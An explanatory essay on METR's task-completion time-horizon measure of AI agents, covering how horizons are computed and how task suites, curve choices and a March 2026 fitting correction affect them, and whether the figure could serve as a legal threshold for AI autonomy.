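# Task-Completion Time Horizons as a Legal Threshold for AI Autonomy

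## What a time horizon is and why a law might use it

A task-completion time horizon measures how hard a task an artificial intelligence system can finish without human help, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Researchers find out how long skilled people need for each task in a fixed collection, test the AI system on the same tasks, and find the task length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50 percent. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, more often at shorter ones and less often at longer ones. The measure dates from 2025 and soon became one of the most closely watched measures of AI progress. A legislature that wanted AI systems to remain supervised tools might use it as a legal threshold, banning systems whose horizon exceeds a set number of hours or subjecting them to licensing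 or other duties.

Suppose a small shop hires a freelance programmer to repair the order form on its website. The programmer has never seen the site and needs two hours. The owner then gives the same job, with the same instructions, to an AI agent, which is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. The agent may take ten minutes or forty, and it may fail. For the time horizon, this is a two-hour job however long the agent takes, and the only result that matters is whether the agent completes it. If the agent attempts many jobs of different lengths and its success rate drops to one half at around two hours, then two hours is its 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon is the length at which it would succeed four times in five, which is always shorter.

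The research nonprofit METR developed the time-horizon measure and publishes the results. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's horizon as the task duration, measured by how long human experts take, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed with a given reliability.

### Human time

The time-horizon scale depends on how long tasks take people. To measure this, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as fast as they can. Each timed attempt is called a baseline. A task's human time is the geometric mean of its successful baselines, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure,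 used more than 800 baselines totaling 2,529 hours for a suite of 170 tasks. It used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that had no baselines.

One of the tasks, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

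METR counts only coherent pieces of work as tasks. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This restriction is useful to a legislator because, without it, a developer or regulator could lengthen or shorten a horizon just by bundling small jobs together or splitting large ones up.

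The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed doing it. METR's contractors start each task without knowing the project, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, not to someone who already works on it. When Kwa and colleagues tested repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. The same repair might therefore be a one-hour task for a maintainer and a task of five hours or more for a contractor. A statute that set a threshold in hours without specifying whose hours would leave it uncertain by a factor of about 5 to 18.

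### What the number does not mean

METR rejects the common reading that an AI with a two-hour horizon can work by itself for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go where a person would write, test and rewrite. An agent with a horizon of many hours may therefore need only a fraction of that time to finish a task of that length. A slow agent could also run all night and have a horizon of only minutes.

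An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR examined an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% describes success across a mix of tasks, not the chance of success on each one, so someone who knew only the horizon could not tell which group a new task would fall into.

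METR's tasks also don't represent work in general. They are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. That same week, METR estimated that the leading models' horizon on its own suite was far above four hours. The two figures may cover different models and ways of judging success, so they can't be compared directly. But OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on the jobs its employees assign than on the tidier tasks in METR's original suite.

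METR's staff have complained for some time that people over-interpret its time-horizon graph. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, told *MIT Technology Review* that people are "reading too much into the graph", according to the writer Derek Thompson. A legal threshold based on the graph would give many more people, some with money at stake, a reason to misread it.

### From t-AGI to a work week

Kwa and colleagues credit the researcher Richard Ngo with the idea of measuring AI systems on a scale of human time. In 2023 Ngo argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches people across most intellectual work, should be treated as a matter of degree. He defined a "t-AGI" as a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at quick trivia and at judging whether a sentence is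 grammatical. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at problem sets, short articles and most white-collar tasks, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects or making new scientific discoveries.

METR kept Ngo's use of human working time as the measure but changed much of the rest. It tests agents on a particular suite of tasks instead of most cognitive work, requires them to reach a pass mark on each task instead of outdoing most experts, and fixes a success rate, which Ngo did not. These changes turned a way of talking about progress into a test that a laboratory can run in a week or two. They also gave up generality, which a law on autonomous AI in general would most need.

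Readers of Ngo's proposal raised an objection that also applies to METR's version. Summarising a ten-thousand-page book and inventing a new type of laser sensor may both take a person a month, but the inventor spends that month developing concepts that exist nowhere else, and an AI might manage the summary many years before the invention. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all tasks of equal length at once, and claimed only that the dates would be closer together than one would otherwise expect. The usefulness of a single legal threshold depends partly on how close together those dates are, which is an empirical question.

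Measured horizons have grown very fast. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, at 110 minutes, with horizons doubling about every seven months in between. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update shows recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finishing tasks that take a person about a work week.

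### Why a legislature might want it

Proposals to confine AI to the role of a tool have to define "autonomous", which is hard to do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cites several attempts. One scheme defines five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. Another treats autonomy as a choice that people make when they deploy a system, separate from what the system can do. The study also cites an argument that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy. It gives no precise definition of its own. Research can do without one, but a statute that lacked one would leave developers unable to tell in advance whether a product is legal, and courts would have little to go on except the opinions of rival experts.

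Unlike these definitions, a time horizon has a unit, a measurement procedure and an order, so one system can be placed above another or above a threshold. It also concerns work done without help, which is close to what worries people about autonomous AI. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure with governance in mind, pointing out that many leading developers had promised to match their safeguards to measured capabilities, and that such promises need benchmarks that can track those capabilities.

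Existing law mostly relies on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a legal analysis of five definitions from American and European measures, notes that regulators can measure and verify compute and that developers can estimate it before training begins. A time horizon has neither advantage in full, and nobody can measure it before the model exists. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and compute becomes a weaker proxy as developers learn to train capable models with fewer operations. It is even less useful for judging how independently a model can work, because it stays the same whether a company puts the model in a chat window or in a scaffold that lets it work through the night. A time horizon measures capability directly, but capability is still a proxy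 for risk, since a system that can write software for a week unaided is not necessarily dangerous.

No known statute, bill or treaty draft sets a line in task length. None has surfaced in news coverage up to the end of November 2026, though a draft that reporters have not read closely could contain one. The five definitions in the legal analysis include capability language, but none of it refers to the length of tasks:

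- President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, covered models with high performance at tasks that pose serious security risks, including the evasion of human control through deception. It did not say how high.
- California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, at one stage covered models that would match, on common benchmarks, a model of a certain size from 2024. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million.
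- The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities" and leaves their evaluation to technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks.

California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the most advanced models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The AI Act seems the easiest of these texts to adapt to time horizons. The European Commission may supplement the Act's benchmarks and indicators as technology changes, and the criteria in Annex XIII already mention a model's "level of autonomy" without specifying a unit. A time horizon could serve as evidence of that autonomy without a new statute. It would carry less weight than a threshold, since the Commission would consider it alongside other evidence and no particular value would decide the case.

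Amendments to SB 1047 removed a capability clause but kept the compute threshold. This suggests a practical difficulty with capability clauses, which require companies to predict a test result, whereas companies can look up a compute figure in their own records.

### How long agents actually work alone

A lawmaker might prefer to regulate what agents do in practice, by counting the minutes an agent works before a person steps in. Anthropic has measured this for Claude Code, its programming agent. It recorded the length of each turn, from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026, then fell slightly. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 at the time was nearly five hours.

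Anthropic warns against comparing these figures directly. The five hours measure difficulty in human time, on a test with no human interaction or real consequences, while the minutes measure elapsed time in a product where Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt. The longest turns lengthened smoothly, without the jumps one would expect at each new model release if capability alone were driving the increase. Anthropic infers that users were extending more trust and that the models could already handle more independence than they were getting. That inference matters for law and is reasonable, but it comes from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software.

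Supervision also changed as users gained experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. A rule that equated human control with approving every action would treat them as having given up control, though this evidence suggests many had not. Anthropic therefore advises policymakers not to mandate particular forms of involvement, and to focus instead on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells the agent, so the advice suits its interests, but the interruption data support it.

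A legal limit on running time would also be a poor substitute for a limit on the horizon, because faster models do more work per minute. Anthropic's Fast Mode, for example, produces output 2.5 times as quickly as the standard version of the same model. As models get faster, a thirty-minute cap would allow more unsupervised work every year without any change in the law. Measuring tasks in human time avoids this problem, because a task that takes the freelancer two hours counts as two hours however fast the agent works.

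However, a horizon does not measure whether anyone is supervising the agent. An agent with a horizon of a week is working as a tool if its user checks every step, while one with a horizon of ten minutes is not if it runs unattended on a hospital's records. If the aim is supervision, a horizon threshold could identify the systems for which supervision matters most, but the law would still need a separate rule on how people deploy them. Applying that rule might not require running the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code surrounding an agent against a taxonomy of autonomy, which avoids the cost and risk of observing the agent at work. Such a score describes the arrangements around an agent but not how hard a task it could finish, so it could complement a horizon but not replace it.

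## How the number is computed from test results

METR calculates a time horizon from roughly a thousand test runs in a fixed sequence of steps. At each step, METR made a choice that another competent tester could have made differently. A statute that set a limit in hours would also adopt all of these choices.

### Timing people

Contractors attempt each task in the same computing environment the agents will use, while METR records their screens and audio to catch cheating. Kwa and colleagues paid them bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's public data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the typical number of attempts at about four per task.

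METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Suppose three freelancers repair the shop's order form in 30 minutes, one hour and eight hours. The ordinary average of these times is 3 hours and 10 minutes, although two of the three freelancers finished within an hour. The geometric mean is about 95 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted the agents' results better than the ordinary average did.

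METR uses only successful attempts to estimate how long a task takes people. In HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the tasks longer than a minute, it kept 286 of about 460 attempts. Many of the failures reveal little about the task, because contractors lacked the right expertise, got bored, or gave up early when the payment scheme made it worthwhile to move on to something easier. But some people surely failed because the task was hard, and dropping their attempts makes the estimated time too short. This matters most for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. When Kwa and colleagues applied the agents' method to the contractors, they found a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half for people paid to work for up to eight hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed human attempts into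 account raises the agents' horizons by 28% to 47%.

An error in the other direction affects the strongest agents. METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) estimates that 80% of timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. METR has no usable human times for about 29% of tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. With this much noise, some tasks have the longest recorded times only because the people who attempted them were unusually slow or the expert guessed too high, and an agent that passes them gets too much credit.

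To estimate how much noise in the task lengths raises the measured time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR added more noise, measured how the horizon grew, and extrapolated backward to zero noise. This gave a horizon of about 7 hours and 40 minutes instead of 12 hours. METR puts little weight on the exact figure because the same amount of added noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

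The published calculation treats every human time as exact. ErnestScribbler tested what would happen if all the times were off in the same direction, by as much as individual people typically differ from one another, and found that horizons changed by a factor of 2.3. A regulator that happened to hire slow contractors would therefore get longer horizons for the same AI systems.

### Running the agent

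The agent attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now launches six. Each run ends in a pass or a fail. When a task's scoring program gives a score on a continuous scale, METR sets a pass mark meant to represent human performance. For a handful of machine-learning research tasks, METR first assigns a human time of eight hours, then sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours.

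Repeated runs on the same task give less information than independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the runs were independent, with the success rates that a standard fitted curve predicts, all of an agent's runs on a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. In the actual data, this happens 83% of the time. A regulator who wanted a more precise horizon would therefore need more tasks, because extra runs on the same ones would mostly repeat earlier results.

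Some tasks are closely related, such as making a 3×3 crossword and making a 5×5 one. METR groups these into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between counting every task fully and counting every family once. METR found that removing the weighting changes horizons by less than 10%.

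### Fitting the curve

By this point METR has a human time and a share of successful runs for each task. It then fits a curve to these points, separately for each agent, using this formula:

log-odds of success = a − b · log₂(t)

Here t is the task's human time in minutes. The odds of success are the number of successes expected for each failure, so an 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and a 50% rate means even odds. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is about 1.39 at an 80% success rate, zero at 50%, and negative below that. The term log₂(t) is the number of times one minute must double to reach t, so it is 3 for an eight-minute task and about 9 for an eight-hour one. The number a is the agent's log-odds on a one-minute task, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time t doubles. A computer searches for the a and b that make the recorded passes and failures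 most probable.

The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds of success are zero, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are 1.39. METR reads both off the same curve rather than measuring the 80% horizon separately. In a discussion of METR's data, a participant in the work said the 80% figure was initially "an afterthought".

Logistic curves of this kind come from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardized exams. Exam designers estimate how hard each question is from how well people answer it. METR instead sets each task's difficulty in advance, based on how long it takes humans, and estimates only the agent's ability. Kwa and colleagues point out that this lets them compute each agent's horizon without using any other agent's scores. This is useful in a legal test because a company's result can't change when a competitor releases a new model.

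### GPT-5 worked through

In 2025, METR reported a 50% horizon of 137 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread that followed METR's releases, lists METR's 80% horizon for the model as 25 minutes. Under the formula, these two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve.

A 137-minute task is about 5.5 times as long as a 25-minute task, which is 2.45 doublings. The log-odds fall from 1.39 to zero between those lengths. Dividing 1.39 by 2.45 gives a slope b of about 0.565 per doubling, and a is then about 4.0. Predicted success at any other length follows from how many doublings separate it from 137 minutes.

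| Human time of the task | Doublings from 2 h 17 min | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −3.19 | +1.80 | 86% |
| 25 minutes | −2.45 | +1.39 | 80% |
| 1 hour | −1.19 | +0.67 | 66% |
| 2 h 17 min | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | +0.81 | −0.46 | 39% |
| 8 hours | +1.81 | −1.02 | 26% |
| 16 hours | +2.81 | −1.59 | 17% |

The success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer, both below and above the horizon. A law that banned systems with a 50% horizon above three hours would have allowed GPT-5, even though the curve predicts that GPT-5 completes about one in four tasks that take a person a full working day.

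The slope also differs between agents. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The ratio between them is about ten, compared with 5.5 for GPT-5. Opus 4.6 has a much longer horizon than GPT-5, and its success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer. Two systems with the same 50% horizon could still have quite different success rates on very short or very long tasks.

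There is also some dispute about what an 80% horizon means. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) describes two definitions: the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, and the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a task picked at random from those of that length. The second horizon is shorter because some tasks are much harder than their length suggests, which lowers the average success rate. Moss thinks METR's figure is roughly the first, and argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

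Barry, who wrote METR's March note, replies that the figure should already be close to the random-task version. METR's formula has no term for task difficulty, so differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length make the curve shallower. Barry's argument looks stronger, since METR fits the curve to passes and failures across all the tasks. Still, a statute with an 80% threshold would do well to specify which definition it uses.

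### What other curves give

A METR employee, commenting in a personal capacity on shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025), noted that the logistic curve is one of many that fit the data reasonably well, and that horizons also grow exponentially when other curves are used. An individual model's horizon depends more on the choice of curve, especially if the model can complete nearly every task in the suite.

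Part of the trouble is that agents sometimes fail very easy tasks, on which the logistic curve predicts almost certain success. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of tasks and the agent manages 90%, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to give those failures a higher probability. For an ordinary agent, failures on long tasks limit how far the flattened curve can stretch. But Opus 4.6 passed many of the long tasks, and the suite has few tasks above its level and none longer than 30 hours, so little data constrained the far end of its curve.

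METR demonstrated the effect by changing the Opus 4.6 data so that every run on a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. Although this improved the model's record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. A developer slightly above a legal limit on the 50% horizon could therefore get back under it by fixing its model's careless mistakes on trivial tasks, even though the model would be more capable than before.

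METR then tried about ten other ways of computing the horizon. These included giving all agents the same slope, capping predicted success at 99.5%, using curves that allow for more failures on easy tasks, and replacing the formula with a simple rolling average of success rates. For Opus 4.6, the results varied by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% horizon and about 2 at the 80% horizon. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%, and many raised their 80% horizons. The results generally stayed within METR's confidence intervals, which are very wide.

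To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the results for the omitted family. The logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best. It gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of roughly 8 hours and 20 minutes, compared with 12 hours on the curve METR publishes. Under a law with a ten-hour limit, the legal status of Opus 4.6 would have depended on which curve the regulator used.

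If a legal test used a shared slope, every agent's 80% horizon would be the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so a legislator could set the same threshold with either one by changing the number of hours. A shared slope would also lose the independence that Kwa and colleagues valued, because adding an agent to the data would slightly change the slope and therefore every other agent's horizon. A regulator could avoid this by fixing the slope once, but the fit would slowly get worse.

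### Why equal multiples are not equal steps

All of these logistic curves assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, so going from two minutes to four is as big a step for an AI system as going from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

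They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data, provided that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. All 26 systems share this curve, which converts human time into difficulty for AI. In a second, more elaborate model, they also gave each task its own difficulty, scattered around the value its human time predicts, and allowed for similarities within families and between repeated runs.

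In METR's suite, the difficulty of tasks for AI systems, plotted against task length, is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult than a three-minute one.

If an agent has a 50% horizon of three minutes and finds 30-minute tasks only slightly harder, it already succeeds on nearly half of those, and a small improvement will raise its horizon to 30 minutes. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but difficulty rises steadily over that range, so the agent has to become much more capable. The two increases look identical on METR's graph, which uses a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that the systems with horizons of about 4 and 15 minutes differed little in their chances of success at any task length.

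They checked their models by predicting results on task families left out of the fitting, and scored the predictions on twelve measures. Both models beat the shared-slope logistic curve on all twelve, and that curve had beaten METR's original method on eleven. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, some of which moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. These were mainly models of the GPT-4 generation. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the refit would have little effect on a legal limit set at several hours.

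The finding could matter more as METR and others add longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond the current range, and they warn that checks based on the straight-line formula would not detect a new flat stretch. If one lay between, say, two days and two weeks of human time, a one-week limit would separate systems of almost equal ability, and a minor upgrade could move a product from well below the limit to well above it. If a law added duties at each tenfold increase, some steps would represent large gains in capability and others hardly any. A drafter looking for such a stretch would want to check the appendices on difficulty estimation and time-horizon diagnostics in METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues.

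A law could avoid this problem by setting the limit on ability itself. The fitted formulas give each system an ability score, a, which does not depend on converting difficulty back into hours. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores to compare them with METR's published horizons, and the scores matched those horizons almost perfectly, more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's figures may therefore be a good measure of ability that is only labeled in hours. But the hours make the measure attractive to a legislature, since the public can picture a week's work but not an ability score of 4.

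### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculation. The code that fitted the curves penalized steep slopes. This kind of penalty, called regularization, is common in statistics and is meant to keep a fit from reaching extreme values when data are scarce. METR had no good reason to push the slopes toward zero, and the penalty made every curve slightly too shallow.

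The penalty's effect depended on how capable the agent was. Flattening the curve tilts it around the lengths where most of the tasks lie, which moves the 50% point further from those lengths. This made the 50% horizon longer for strong agents, which pass most of the tasks, and shorter for weak ones. The 80% horizons were generally too low. When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and that of Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, as tdko reported at the time.

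METR published the first Opus 4.6 figure on 20 February and corrected it on 3 March. Under a law with a limit of 13 hours, the model would have been illegal, or in need of a license, for those eleven days and then legal again, although the model, the tasks and the test runs had not changed. METR's confidence intervals did not account for this kind of error, because METR computed them by resampling the tasks and runs and fitting the same faulty curve each time. The correction raised most 80% horizons, so a law that set its limit on the 80% horizon could have put systems over the limit on 3 March that had been under it the day before.

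The mistake was minor for METR's original purpose, which was to measure the trend. Horizons had recently been doubling about every four months, so the difference between 12 and 14.5 hours amounts to about a month of progress. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had varied the strength of the penalty and found that the growth trend hardly changed. They wrote that they trusted the trend more than the horizon of any particular model. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time also changed by less than 10% in every variation, while individual horizons changed much more. An error that makes all horizons 20% too long doesn't change the doubling time, but it can put some systems on the wrong side of a legal limit.

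A legislature could write the formula and its settings into an annex to the law. Companies could then compute their own results in advance, but a mistake like this one would remain binding until someone amended the annex. If the law instead referred to the figures that a named tester currently publishes, the tester could change which systems are legal by editing its code. In both cases the law would have to specify whether a corrected figure applies from the day of the correction or from the model's release, and what happens to penalties already imposed.

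## How the choice of tasks changes the number

In January 2026 METR replaced its task suite, and the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although OpenAI had not changed the model. A law with a three-hour limit would have allowed GPT-5 based on the old suite and banned it based on the new one. A horizon depends on both the AI system and the task suite, so a statute that set a limit in hours without naming a suite would leave that limit undefined.

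### What the suites contain

METR's first suite, TH1, dates from March 2025 and has 170 tasks, which Witkin's critique *Against the METR graph* sorts by origin. Sixty-six, nearly four in ten, are single-step tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST and take between about a minute and 30 hours. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research tasks that take at least eight hours. The single-step tasks have little to do with autonomy, but they help determine the curve from which METR calculates the horizon.

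METR wants its tasks to be fair to both people and agents, so the instructions contain everything needed and a program can check the result. Kwa and colleagues listed five ways this makes the tasks unlike real work. Automatic scoring leaves little room for open-ended problems or value judgments. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to economize on a scarce resource, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. By contrast, when a freelancer repairs a shop's order form, the owner may not know exactly what the form should do, a bad repair loses orders, and another programmer may be editing the site the same afternoon.

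Witkin also checked how many of the tasks AI models could have seen in training. He matched 35 of TH1's 46 HCAST task families to METR's records. Eleven of those families have public solutions, and another ten consist of public tasks without public solutions. If a model had memorized some of the answers, its measured horizon would be too long, though Witkin's count can't show by how much.

### The same models on two suites

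The January 2026 suite, TH1.1, has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly to fix confusing descriptions, scoring errors, and loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then produced new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1, and lists old and new figures side by side for seven of them.

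| Model | 50% horizon on TH1 (minutes) | 50% horizon on TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

The seven models ranked in the same order on both suites, but the gaps between their horizons changed a lot. GPT-5's horizon was about 16 times that of GPT-4 1106 on the old suite and about 59 times on the new one. At least for these seven models, a rule that banned systems more capable than a named reference model would have given the same results on both suites, while a rule with a threshold in hours would not.

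METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It had also switched to different testing software, but this made little difference on the new suite, where o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes on the old software and 119 on the new. The large fall in the two GPT-4 figures probably reflects a small change in results. Both models have horizons between about 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems, so a few extra failures can change the horizon a lot.

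METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. It considers the new suite better and thinks the change in what the suite measures is worth accepting. That is sensible for a research group, but for a legislature it means there is no agreed population of tasks from which both suites are samples, and so no true horizon that one suite estimates better than the other. If GPT-5's developer had challenged a ban in court, METR could have shown that TH1.1 had fewer broken tasks, but not that 214 minutes was correct and 138 minutes was wrong.

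### Running out of long tasks

A statute could name TH1.1 and forbid changes to it, but the suite would then have been useful for only a few months. A suite becomes saturated when the best systems fail too few of its tasks for it to rank them, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described TH1.1 as nearly saturated. According to Cotra, the suite contained 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

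With so few long tasks, each one has a large effect on the measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a model's horizon can rise considerably if it passes some of the tasks longer than eight hours, even through luck or overfitting. The lengths of these tasks are also the least certain. METR had timed people on six of the 14 longest tasks in TH1 but only five of the 31 in TH1.1, and it estimated the rest.

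On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. If a law had set a limit of 40 hours that spring, nobody could have used the suite to tell whether the strongest systems exceeded it.

Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new suite, TH2, in November 2026. It includes more open-ended tasks, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Faisal's reported work-week horizon for GPT-6 Astra comes from this update. The jump from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a work week therefore can't be attributed to better models alone, since the tasks changed too. METR could separate the two effects by running the same models on both suites, as it did in January, although saturation limits how well TH1.1 can measure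 the newest models.

### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues tried to estimate how much better agents did because the tasks were tidier than real work. They scored every task that takes a person a minute or more on 16 "messiness factors", which describe how their tasks differ from real work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks. Witkin notes that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the paper's main result because those tasks are the most like a software engineer's job.

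The 30% figure is a weaker basis for a legal threshold than Witkin suggests. It is a success rate across tasks of many lengths, so if the messier tasks were also longer, their length explains some of the shortfall. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier and are far behind current ones. A milder form of the criticism still holds, because even the messiest of these tasks comes with complete instructions and a scoring program, and work outside the suite can be messier.

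*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested whether a set of task features, chosen in advance, helped to explain which of METR's tasks AI systems pass. The only feature that did was whether a task needs only known approaches, and that was barely significant on one measure. The analyst still believes that AI systems are much better at some kinds of work than others, and suspects that METR's tasks are too alike to show it. If so, a regulator could not use METR's data to adjust a METR horizon for other kinds of work, and would have to test agents on that work directly.

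### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November update included some tasks of this kind, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

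These results are less negative than they first appear, because models improved within a year. METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Faisal, however, reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. The accounts may be compatible if METR's bar is below the level at which a model is actually useful, or if Faisal counts a borderline result as a miss. The improvement holds in either case, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

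The way models are trained gives a reason to expect a gap between these tasks and the rest of the suite. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check an answer at once, but it is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. METR's suites consist mainly of tasks with quick, automatic checks, so they measure agents on the kind of work their training suits best.

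METR reports its judgment results as grades rather than time horizons. A developer could face a 40-hour time-horizon limit on coding tasks and have no equivalent figure for its model's ability to plan a research program. Someone worried about AI systems that direct their own work might care more about the planning.

### Horizons inside companies

Companies have begun to publish how well agents do on the jobs that their own employees assign. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier examines researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimates how long each task would take a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain. Between January and July, success rates generally rose at every task length, but a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to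 eight hours.

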